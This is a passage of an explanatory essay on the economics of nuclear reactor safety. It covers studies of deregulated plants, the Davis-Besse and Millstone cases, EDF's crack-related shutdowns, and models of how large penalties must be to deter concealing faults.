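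Davis and Wolfram followed every American reactor month by month over 40 years, and compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. Output at the sold reactors rose relative to the others. The study's abstract reports a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, while a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), reports 10 percentage points. A reactor that goes from 80% to 90% of its maximum output gains 10 percentage points, or 12.5%. Percentage points fit the study's estimate of over 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, because the 48 sold reactors, at about 1,000 MW each, could produce at most 420 billion, and a tenth of that is 42 billion.

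A gain of that size equals about 36 more days of full output per reactor per year. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra electricity at roughly $2.5bn a year, or $52m for each sold reactor, and almost all of this was profit.

The gain came mainly from fewer and shorter outages, and it was largest in spring and autumn, when most reactors refuel. This could be good or bad for safety. A reactor that breaks down less often is probably in better condition. But an owner can shorten a refuelling outage by planning better and hiring more crews, or by postponing some inspections to the next one, and the output figures would look the same either way.

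Davis and Wolfram therefore had a clear prediction about output but none about safety, because they thought the effect on safety would depend on whether running a plant efficiently and running it safely go together or conflict. In the 2011 working paper, Hausman modeled maintenance decisions and similarly concluded that safety should improve after deregulation only under certain conditions.

### The safety record at the sold reactors

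Any study of the sales has to allow for a large improvement across the whole industry. According to the NRC, the country's 104 reactors had about 50 unplanned scrams in the 2007 financial year, down from more than 500 in 1985. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which control rods move rapidly into the core to stop the chain reaction. A researcher who compared the sold reactors only before and after their sale would credit the new owners with a decline that was happening across the industry.

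Hausman used difference-in-differences to avoid this. Suppose that scrams fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at unsold ones. The drop was 0.5 at sold reactors and 0.3 at unsold ones, so the estimated effect of the sale is the difference, a reduction of 0.2 a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. If utilities had sold reactors just after a run of bad years, for example, scrams at those reactors would have fallen somewhat anyway. Hausman also allowed for differences in the reactors' technology and size.

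The study counted initiating events (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction), fires, and escalated enforcement actions, which the NRC takes over more serious violations. It also measured how much radiation employees received. Hausman found that all four measures fell at merchant plants relative to the other plants. The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but the results held up in several specifications.

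Reactors that run for more of the year have more time in which to malfunction, so even an unchanged number of malfunctions a year would have been a modest improvement. If a reactor goes from running 80% of the time to 90% and has the same number of malfunctions a year, its rate per hour of operation falls by 11%.

Hausman attributes the improvement to better management and maintenance by owners with more output to lose. Some of the four measures support this explanation better than others. An initiating event can make the owner lose output, so a profit-seeking owner would want fewer of them even if it didn't care about public safety. The number of enforcement actions depends partly on inspectors' discretion. Radiation exposure may have fallen because outages became shorter. Workers can reach the most radioactive parts of a reactor only while it is stopped, so shorter outages would probably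 lower their exposure even if they skipped necessary inspections.

Davis and Wolfram ran a smaller test of their own, using only scrams. In a preliminary draft, they reported that scrams fell after the sales, but the p-value was 0.09. If the sales had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5% in scrams. They considered scrams a highly imperfect measure of safety and called the result suggestive.

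Hausman's conclusions became firmer. The working paper said that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", but the article published in 2014 said that it improved.

### The dispute over the result

The evidence for the stronger conclusion weakened when Lei and Tsai (2019) replicated the analysis of initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They found several problems with its methods and data. After they corrected these, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

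Hausman (2019) replied to Lei and Tsai in *Comment*, a two-page paper in the same issue of *Energy Economics*. The abstract says that the reply addresses the issues they raised, but not whether Hausman accepts or rejects them.

The dependence on 2008 and 2009 is a reason for doubt, because a lasting improvement in management should show up in more than two years of data. Merchant plants may have been lucky in those years, or the others unlucky. But with so few events to count, dropping two years could also make a real effect statistically insignificant.

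A simplified example shows how easily this happens. Suppose that each half of the fleet would normally have 25 scrams a year, and that the sales actually cut the number at merchant plants to 20. Over eight years, the unsold plants would have about 200 scrams and the merchant plants 160. Chance variation in the gap between two such counts is about 19 (the square root of their sum), so a gap of 40 is just over twice that and counts as statistically significant. Over six years, the gap would be 30 and the chance variation about 16, which falls just short of significance even though the sales improved safety by the same amount.

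The example does not show that Hausman's original estimate was right, because Lei and Tsai also found a smaller effect when they included every year. But it does mean that their result is weak evidence of no improvement at all. The data are stronger evidence against a large deterioration. If scrams at merchant plants had risen by half, the gap over eight years would have been about 100, compared with chance variation of 22, and researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

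So it is doubtful that merchant ownership reduced malfunctions, but fairly clear that it did not greatly increase them. Lei and Tsai still find a benefit, though a smaller one. Their criticism concerns initiating events, so it does not affect Hausman's findings on fires, enforcement and radiation. Those findings are also noisy and deserve little weight until they are replicated.

### Risks the experiment could not measure

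Hausman considers catastrophe the most important risk, but the data include no catastrophes. Hausman therefore had to assume that plants with more fires and malfunctions are also more likely to have one.

Severe accidents are too rare to test directly whether the sales made reactors less safe. At the rate implied by the NRC's 1986 estimate, roughly 0.006% per reactor per year, the expected number of severe accidents at the 48 sold reactors over ten years would be 0.03. Even if the sales had tripled the risk, there would have been a better than 90% chance of seeing no accident. The critics' most serious fear, that owners would neglect checks against very rare failures, could therefore be correct without affecting any of Hausman's results.

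Hausman also notes that merchant reactors had historically earned very large operating profits. Their owners therefore had a great deal to lose from a long shutdown and plenty of money for maintenance. The experiment is a fair test of how a high daily margin affects safety but a poor test of the effects of financial strain, since an owner who is short of cash may skip repairs that a richer owner would pay for. Hausman's caveats about plants close to retirement and weak regulators also apply.

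### Fewer interruptions after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC supervised reactors much more strictly. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tracked unplanned outages at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. Its data covered 5,349 runs, each from a restart to the next outage.

Unplanned outages matter for safety because over 70% of them began with a scram. A scram at high power puts extreme stress on equipment, and a second failure may then compound the first. A yearly count of outages can mislead, however, because a reactor that spends more time out of service has fewer chances to break down, so its count falls even if it is no more reliable when running. The risk of an unplanned outage is also high in the first few days of a run, then drops and levels off, and rises again if the run is long.

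David and colleagues therefore estimated the hazard, which is the risk that a reactor will have an unplanned outage at a given moment if it has run without one until then. In simplified notation, their model was

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*).

Here *t* is the time since the restart, and *h*₀ is the pattern of risk over a run, which all reactors share. The number *a* is specific to each reactor in each period, and *x* stands for other facts about the run, such as how recently the reactor had refuelled and how long the previous outage lasted. Comparing *a* for the same reactor between periods gives the change in its risk in otherwise similar circumstances.

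| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run before any outage, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Share of outages that were unplanned | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| Days of running per unplanned outage | 36 | 49 | 87 |
| Adjusted risk of an unplanned outage | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

*The third row follows from the first two. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted risk are 0.73 to 0.87 in 1980–85 and 0.46 to 0.56 in 1986–91.*

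The average run doubled from 26 days to 53, but this average includes runs that ended in planned outages, so part of the increase reflects less frequent refuelling. The adjusted figure, a fall of about half in the risk of an unplanned outage, is a better guide. The raw figures in the third row give a fall of nearly 60%.

This before-and-after study had no unaffected group of reactors for comparison, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the improvement. David and colleagues give two reasons to think regulation played a major part. First, plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but these improved faster in their second decade, once the reforms had had time to take effect. Second, the improvement was concentrated where regulators had most reason to intervene. Of the 15 reactors with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15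 with the lowest. Very bad records tend to improve by chance, but if chance explained this pattern, very good records should have worsened, and they did not.

Fewer outages also saved money. At the 27 reactors that improved significantly, the time lost to unplanned outages fell by a total of 125 days a year, which David and colleagues valued at $48m in replacement power. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to make this kind of safety improvement. Utilities had the same reason before 1979, but many did much less to reduce outages, perhaps because their customers paid for most of the lost output.

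Yet Rust and Rothwell found that reactors spent a slightly larger share of their time in forced outages, because each outage lasted longer. Safety therefore appears much better if judged by the number of interruptions, but slightly worse if judged by the time lost.

### What a falling count can mean

An owner can reduce shutdowns by letting a reactor keep running when something is wrong. David and colleagues thought this implausible in the United States, where reactors have to shut down automatically when certain readings go beyond set limits. Under close supervision, owners would have had little room to loosen those limits. Better instruments did allow some owners to adjust the limits legitimately, which prevented shutdowns caused by false alarms. This also improved safety, because an unnecessary automatic shutdown stresses the equipment as much as a necessary one.

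A plant appears to improve if staff stop reporting small faults and to get worse if they start reporting them conscientiously, although over several years the reports may help engineers fix problems before they cause a shutdown. From 1984 the NRC required owners to report every event that called on a reactor's safety systems, which should have raised the number of recorded events. The decline in the late 1980s is more convincing because it happened despite this rule. Scrams are also hard to hide because the plant stops sending out power. A small fire or a breach of procedure is easier to leave out of the record, so a fall in reports of either is weaker evidence of improvement.

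Even honestly reported counts can miss the most serious danger. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island had a twin on the same site. Before the accident, the twin had the lowest risk of unplanned outage of the 47 reactors in the study by David and colleagues, about a quarter of the average. It also had the same cooling-system valve flaw that played a major role in the accident.

Delay before a reactor opens is also expensive for an owner with a plant ready to run. More recently, Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared American reactors by how long regulators took to grant their operating licences. A 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer reported incidents per month once the reactor was running, after allowing for its age, its technical features, and economic and political conditions. Benson counted only low-level incidents with standard reporting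 criteria, which leave owners less discretion over what to report. The longer reviews may have found faults that would otherwise have caused incidents later. The reactors that received them may also have already differed in unrecorded ways, and Benson says the study cannot establish cause.

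## Postponed inspections at nuclear plants

Congressional auditors, federal prosecutors and the NRC's Inspector General all investigated how the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came to postpone an inspection in the winter of 2001–02. The records of the case are much better evidence of the owner's reasons than fleet-wide statistics, which cannot show why any one owner delayed an inspection.

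### From a crack in South Carolina to a hole in Ohio

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor is a steel dome about six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through it and hold the machinery that raises and lowers the control rods. The water underneath is at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and 2,000 pounds per square inch.

In February 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found small deposits of boric acid around nine nozzles on a similar lid. While repairing the nozzles, they discovered that two had cracks running 165 degrees around the tube, almost halfway. If such a crack spreads far enough, the pressure can shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. The Oconee nozzles had leaked less than a gallon a year, too little for a plant's instruments to detect. Owners therefore had to shut down a reactor and inspect its nozzles to find out whether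 they were cracked.

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Among the reactors most at risk, only Davis-Besse and one in Michigan had no plan to inspect by then. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to inspect after 31 March 2002, when the plant was due to shut down for refuelling anyway.

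NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. Collins, the head of the NRC's reactor office, gave the reasons on 21 November in *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*. All six of the other American reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, so Davis-Besse was very probably leaking too, and its licence allowed no leak from that part of the reactor. FirstEnergy relied on its earlier inspections, but four of the nozzles had never been inspected. The number inspected had also fallen from 65 in 1996 to 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because boric acid hid more of the lid each time.

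At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor by 16 February, run it seven degrees cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days, giving the company 47 of the 90 extra days it had asked for.

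After the shutdown, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found cracked nozzles. In early March they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, down to a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the emergency cooling had also failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have held for two to 13 months after 16 February. If it had held for only two months, waiting until 31 March, as FirstEnergy preferred, would have left about two weeks before it failed.

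### The owner's motive

FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections showed the plant was safe to run. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that the government could prove employees had knowingly made false representations while making this case, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The indictment alleged that engineers claimed to have inspected areas of the lid they could not have inspected, and to have completed corrosion checks they had not. It also alleged that someone had cut shots of heavy acid deposits from an inspection video, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted both employees and acquitted the contractor.

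The subsidiary paid $28m to avoid prosecution, of which just over $23m was penalties and the rest mostly community projects. Prosecutors said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. Spread over 47 days, $23m is about $0.5m a day, which is close to the normal cost of downtime at Davis-Besse. During the plant's 2000 refuelling outage, the company spent $23m on replacement power over 42 days. An inspection in December would have required an extra outage at about this daily cost, while an inspection during refuelling would have added little. Under the decision rule, an owner is most tempted to wait in this situation.

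The evidence about the owner is therefore unusually complete. It shows a financial motive and a specific decision, and the false statements link the two because they were meant to keep the plant running past the deadline.

The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost to FirstEnergy of about $640m. Of this, $348m went on replacement power and $293m on operations, maintenance and capital work, including $47m for a new lid. In April 2002 a company spokesman had expected a new lid to cost $15m to $20m installed, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). FirstEnergy would have had to pay most of the $640m even if it had inspected seven weeks earlier, in December, because the hole was probably already there by then. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years.

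More ordinary decisions let the hole grow. GAO reports that FirstEnergy put off altering the structure above the lid for over a decade, mainly because of the cost. Staff therefore had to clean and inspect the lid through 18 openings, each five inches by seven. In the 2000 outage they left some of the boric acid in place because the restart schedule limited how much work they could do. Acid in the air also fouled the coolers in the reactor building, which workers cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The company came to treat this cleaning as routine maintenance.

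Company and NRC investigations both concluded that managers had ignored the warning signs because they were focused on profits. But risking $640m to save a few days of cleaning was a terrible gamble even for an owner that cared only about profit. Managers probably did not see the gamble, because many engineers believed that leaking water would flash to steam and leave dry acid, which does little harm to steel. Schedule pressure made this belief more dangerous because it left too little time to clean the lid and examine the metal, which was the surest way to find out that the belief was wrong.

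Consultants hired by FirstEnergy for an arbitration with its insurer later concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, according to the NRC, which learned of their report in 2007. If they were right, the delay to February mattered more and the earlier neglect mattered less. But FirstEnergy had money at stake in the arbitration, and its own earlier investigation had concluded that the damage took much longer.

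### Why the NRC agreed to wait

Unlike the owner, the NRC loses no revenue when a reactor stops, but its Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the financial impact of an early shutdown had driven its decision to allow the delay "in large part". The report also noted that one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on owners.

Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, calling the Inspector General's report unfair and misleading. He wrote that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until 16 February, and that the inspection then found nozzle cracks of the size and type they had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, and Meserve thought it unfair to judge them by what they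 learned later. An official in the Inspector General's office stood by the report, but told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that it contained no accusation that the staff had sacrificed public safety. The two sides still disagreed about whether the company's finances had influenced the delay, which the staff also believed to be safe.

GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to settle this, but it did find that the staff had changed their minds without recording why. In September they had concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and there is no record of how FirstEnergy's offer satisfied the other four. One NRC official called the company's measures "window dressing", since running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff did think the operator assigned to emergency cooling would reduce the risk, but after approving the delay they learned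 that the company meant to give the job to someone with other duties. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier, but said the misunderstanding about the operator had not affected the risk assessment.

These gaps are consistent with the Inspector General's finding, but legal caution could also explain them. Some NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant. In 28 years the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after inspectors found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. The Inspector General reported that the head of the reactor office had never intended to issue the Davis-Besse order, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered the office head raising such doubts,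 and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

The deadline was hard to defend because NRC staff had chosen 31 December to give owners about five months to plan, and they could not say why the plant would be less safe on 1 January. In *Revised Davis Besse Order*, an internal email sent with an earlier draft, Strosnider acknowledged the problem with setting a date instead of demanding an immediate shutdown. If the regulator cannot justify the particular date, an owner can ask for a few more weeks.

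Some officials relied on a calculation of the risk. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle failure would cause a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would then damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

In a later written assessment, the NRC estimated the chance of an accident during the seven extra weeks at roughly 1 in 200,000. At those odds, avoiding the risk would have been worth the $23m that FirstEnergy gained only if an accident would have cost more than $4 trillion. If the estimate was right, the delay was easy to justify, even counting the harm to everyone.

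GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion, and so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even without corrosion, the estimate was more than five times the level at which NRC guidance would normally rule out a change to a licence. NRC (2004) disputed this, and NRC officials said they had used a different figure. GAO replied that the higher figure appeared in the agency's own assessment of December 2002. The NRC later did an analysis that included the hole, and put the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000. Spread evenly over the year, that is roughly 1 in 1,300 for seven weeks. At those odds, an accident costing $30bn would have been enough to make the delay's expected cost to society exceed its benefit.

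Meserve was right that the staff did not know about the hole, but they had reason to consider corrosion. The NRC had warned owners about boric acid in 1988, and according to an internal memo from 1994, a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector said he did not remember them and would not have thought them significant at the time.

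### Cost targets at Millstone

Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, got into trouble more slowly. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, a 2001 Yale working paper by MacAvoy and Rosenthal, describes how the company set out in the mid-1980s to become a low-cost producer and kept cutting spending for a decade, despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. Managers met many of their cost targets. In 1996 the NRC refused to let the Millstone reactors run until the company had fixed them, and the company later broke up and auctioned its power plants.

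A cost target creates a backlog when staff find faults faster than the budget lets them make repairs. Managers first fix whatever stops the plant from generating, and leave backup equipment and out-of-date technical records for later. Because the plant keeps running, the savings look harmless. Northeast was planning to cut its nuclear workforce of 3,000 by a third over five years, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*. One of its senior executives said its plants would survive only if the company ran them like a business and stopped "throwing money at issues". Its chief executive said the cuts would not undermine safety.

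Two safety systems at Millstone's third reactor were degraded, one meant to limit the severity of an accident and the other to contain the radioactivity, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (1997). In June 1996 the NRC placed all three Millstone reactors in the watch-list category for plants with weaknesses serious enough to keep them shut (NRC, 1997). That August it ordered the company to hire outsiders to check its corrections. Two years later, when the commissioners considered restarting the third reactor, they had to decide how to monitor the backlog of repairs that the company would finish only after the restart (NRC, 1998).

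The NRC had let the backlog grow. Time reported that Millstone had received 15 waivers from NRC rules since 1990, more than any other nuclear station. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) concluded that the NRC had allowed problems to persist at several plants because it trusted their backup systems and relied on owners' promises to make repairs. The NRC later made much the same mistake at Davis-Besse, where inspectors in 2000 assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor.

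MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that managers accepted a risk that could destroy the company because it was in their own interest. Managers benefited from lower costs, and a long shutdown would hurt them far less than it would hurt shareholders, customers and the public. The board did not restrain them. In their later book, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal examine whether pay tied to cost control encouraged managers to take the risk.

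This matters for the decision rule, which assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the company's losses. A long shutdown deters carelessness only if it also hurts the people who make the decisions. In the earlier example, an owner postpones a $16m check if waiting adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of a $784m fault. A manager whose bonus reflects the full saving but only a tenth of the later loss would postpone it if waiting added less than about 20 points.

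Millstone is weaker evidence than Davis-Besse about the cost of downtime. Most of the cuts saved money rather than time, and the company feared cheaper competitors in a deregulated market. One exception was a practice reported by George Galatis, an engineer at the company. He complained that workers at the oldest reactor were moving hot fuel into the storage pool sooner after a shutdown than the rules allowed, which shortened the refuelling outage. The role of cost cutting is also disputed. NEI Magazine quotes a denial that it caused Millstone's poor performance, and the executive who took over in 1996 found low standards, inefficient procedures and badly damaged relations between staff and managers. Cost cutting and poor management could both have been to blame, since managers who care mostly about budgets may also stop listening to engineers.

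### Shorter outages and maintenance during operation

By 2024, American refuelling outages were about 50 days shorter than in the early 1990s. At a margin of $0.8m a day, that reduction is worth $40m to the owner per refuelling.

Owners achieved part of this by doing more maintenance while the reactor runs. A plant has at least two of most safety components, such as emergency pumps and diesel generators. Its licence lets the owner take one out of service for a limited time, often a few days, to maintain it without stopping the reactor.

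Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 of 10,000 emergencies on average. While one pump is being serviced, the chance of having no working pump rises to 1 in 100. If servicing takes three days a year, the average chance over the year nearly doubles, to 1.8 in 10,000. But if servicing also halves each pump's chance of failing, the average falls to about 0.7 in 10,000, and the plant is safer than it would be without servicing.

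Maintenance during operation can improve safety if it makes the equipment more reliable and the equipment is not out of service for long. Spreading the work over the year also lets a plant use its own experienced staff instead of hurried contractors, and some pumps are needed more during an outage than while the reactor runs. The danger is that workers may have several pieces of equipment apart at once, or that managers may take equipment out of service more often than it needs because each hour of operation is valuable.

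The NRC's maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996, requires plant owners to balance preventing failures through maintenance against the time that maintenance takes equipment out of service. Since 2000 it has also required them to assess the risk of maintenance before starting it. When the NRC inspected Millstone under the rule, it praised how the plant managed risk during operation, but doubted whether the plant's method of balancing failure prevention against time out of service would meet the rule's objective.

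Owners can inspect the reactor lid only when the reactor is stopped. As they move other work out of the outage, the tasks that need a stopped reactor determine more of the outage's length, and each extra day spent on them delays the restart. A plant may restart after 30 days because it serviced its pumps in the summer, while the reactor was running, or because it left acid on the lid.

### What NRC inspectors look for

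The NRC has inspected plants under the Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. The process concentrates inspectors' time on the equipment that matters most for safety, and rates plants by colour, from green for acceptable performance to red for the most serious problems. Davis-Besse had only green ratings until workers found the hole. The process also limited inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance, so inspectors stopped mentioning the leak rates at Davis-Besse, which were within the legal limit. The agency also dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes, because inspectors had higher priorities and rarely used it.

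After Davis-Besse, the NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids, trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion and paid more attention to safety culture, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Many owners replaced their lids with ones made of more crack-resistant alloys.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to revise its oversight process again, to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The revision was part of a wider change in the agency's mandate. Fewer inspection hours need not make plants less safe if the NRC cuts checks that find nothing. But the boric acid procedure would have looked like a good candidate for cutting in 2000, two years before workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid had eaten a cavity in the reactor vessel head.

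### Shutdowns at EDF's reactors in France

French rules on reactor lids had already shown that expensive inspections can encourage owners to make repairs. In the 1990s France required detailed checks of a lid's nozzles at every refuelling, and more frequent checks once the lid showed signs of cracking. According to GAO, the extra inspections cost so much that it made economic sense to replace a lid as soon as cracks appeared. American owners faced no such requirement and mostly kept their old lids until the Davis-Besse incident.

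In late 2021 the French utility EDF faced a problem much like the one at Oconee. During a ten-year inspection of a reactor at Civaux, its engineers found cracks near welds in the pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the core. The cause was stress corrosion, in which a metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF found similar damage in the second reactor at Civaux, and in mid-December it shut the two reactors at Chooz because they had the same design. These four were the largest reactors in its fleet, and power was scarce and expensive that winter. By May 2022, 12 of France's 56 reactors were out of service for inspections or repairs related to the cracks.

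EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and the company reported a net loss of €17.9bn for the year. The cracks were one cause. The pandemic had also delayed ordinary maintenance, and the government made EDF sell extra power to competitors at a low fixed price. EDF had already sold much of its output in advance, so it often had to buy replacement power on the market, where the price averaged about €276 per megawatt-hour in 2022. At that price, each idle day at a reactor the size of those at Chooz cost nearly €10m, many times what Davis-Besse lost per day.

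EDF decided to stop the Chooz reactors without an order from the French nuclear regulator, the ASN. But EDF had to report the cracks to the ASN and satisfy it about the repairs, so the regulator's power probably influenced the decision. The design of the fleet probably did too, because French reactors are built in large series and an accident at one might have forced EDF to shut all the others like it. The state also owned about 84% of EDF, so the company was under less pressure from private shareholders and could expect help with its losses. The case contradicts the simple prediction that an owner will avoid stopping a reactor when stopping is expensive, but it does not show that a private owner with a weaker regulator would have done the same.

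EDF ranked its reactors by how likely they were to have cracks, and left many of the less susceptible ones until planned outages, with the last checks due by 2025. The ASN accepted this approach in July 2022. In early 2023 EDF found a crack at its Penly plant, on a line it had considered less vulnerable. The crack was up to 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. The ASN told EDF to revise its inspection programme.

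## Nuclear incidents that were hidden or understated

EDF told the French regulator about its cracks and lost a great deal of output while it repaired them. An owner who finds a fault during an inspection that no outsider attended could instead say nothing. Whether the owner gains from staying silent depends on what the law requires, how likely someone is to find out, and what happens if they do.

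### What American owners must report

Reporting deadlines in the United States depend on the event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an owner that declares an emergency must tell the NRC within an hour. It has four hours to report a scram of a running reactor, or the start of a shutdown that its licence requires. It has eight hours to report that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or that a fault could have stopped safety equipment from shutting the reactor down, cooling it or containing its radioactivity. According to NRC training material, the deadlines are short because the agency may have to act at once or respond to public concern.

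The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires a plant's owner to submit a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. The limit was 30 days when *Event Reporting Guidelines* (Allison, Harper and colleagues, 1998) explained the rules to owners. The report must describe the state of the plant beforehand, what happened and when, the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, and which backup equipment was available. It must also list planned corrections and any similar earlier events at the plant. An owner generally need not report the failure of a single component if a duplicate in the same system was working, or an event discovered more than three years after it happened.

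Many countries also rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactivity, and how many layers of protection remained, so an event that hurt nobody can reach level 2 or 3.

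Reporting a fault can lead to a reactor shutdown, though the report doesn't shut the reactor down by itself. The fault may already breach the licence. Inspectors may visit and find something worse, or the owner may be unable to explain the failure and therefore to show that restarting is safe. Reports from one plant can also lead to inspections at others, as reports of the cracks at Oconee did.

A crack in a part that still works is much easier to hide than a scram, because perhaps only a few employees and a contractor know about it. The operator may also lose weeks of output by reporting it.

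### When outsiders should distrust silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a firm with verifiable information should find it hard to hide bad news. Suppose that every plant had between zero and ten faults last year and can prove the number at no cost. A plant with none will publish its record, since outsiders would otherwise assume it was average. Outsiders then know that every silent plant had at least one fault, so plants with exactly one now gain by publishing too. This continues until only the plants with ten faults are silent, and outsiders can infer that they had ten.

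The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that five of 100 plants have a serious incident in a given year. If the owners hide all five incidents, an outsider can only estimate a 5% chance that any given plant had one. If four of the five are reported, the fifth plant is one of 96 with no report, and the estimate for each of those falls to about 1%. An owner who hides an incident therefore attracts less suspicion when other owners report theirs.

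A regulator can make it harder for owners to hide bad inspection results by requiring them to file every result, good or bad. A missing result is then suspicious. An owner can still file a false result, but that creates a document investigators may later find.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that reporting a fault would stop the reactor for 20 days and cost the owner $16m, as in the earlier example of a safety check. If the owner hides the fault and someone finds out, it loses the same 20 days and pays an added penalty *F*. If the chance of discovery is *q*, reporting is cheaper on average when

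16 < *q*(16 + *F*), or *F* > 16(1 − *q*)/*q*, in millions of dollars.

If investigators discover one concealment in ten, the penalty has to exceed $144m, because a tenth of $160m is $16m.

| Chance of discovery | Added penalty needed | Equivalent in days of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $16m | 20 |
| 1 in 3 | $32m | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | $144m | 180 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,584m | 1,980 |

*The last column assumes a daily margin of $0.8m.*

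If the margin doubles, reporting costs $32m and the fine needed to deter concealment doubles to $288m, but the shutdown needed remains 180 days. A regulator that punishes concealment with a shutdown therefore doesn't have to adjust the penalty whenever the price of power changes.

Late discovery weakens any penalty. At 8% interest, a loss eight years from now matters about 54% as much to the owner as the same loss today. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine needed to deter concealment therefore rises from $144m to about $280m.

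The chance of discovery depends partly on how many people know. If 20 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. A fine of about $32m would then be enough. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore partly substitute for a very large fine.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) proposed charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would expect on average if they kept quiet. Offenders would then prefer to confess, but breaking the rules would be only slightly more attractive, because a small fine that is sure to be charged replaces a small chance of a large one. The authorities would also save the cost of investigating people who confess.

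A regulator can waive the fine for an owner who reports a fault, but it can't safely waive a necessary repair, so the owner still loses money from downtime. Suppose the downtime costs $16m and a hidden fault has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. If the penalty for concealment is $200m, hiding the fault costs $21.6m on average, because an owner who is caught pays the penalty and also loses the $16m. Reporting is therefore cheaper if the fine for a reported fault is less than $5.6m. If the penalty for concealment is only $100m, hiding the fault costs $11.6m on average, which is less than the cost of reporting it even with no fine.

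### TEPCO's inspection records

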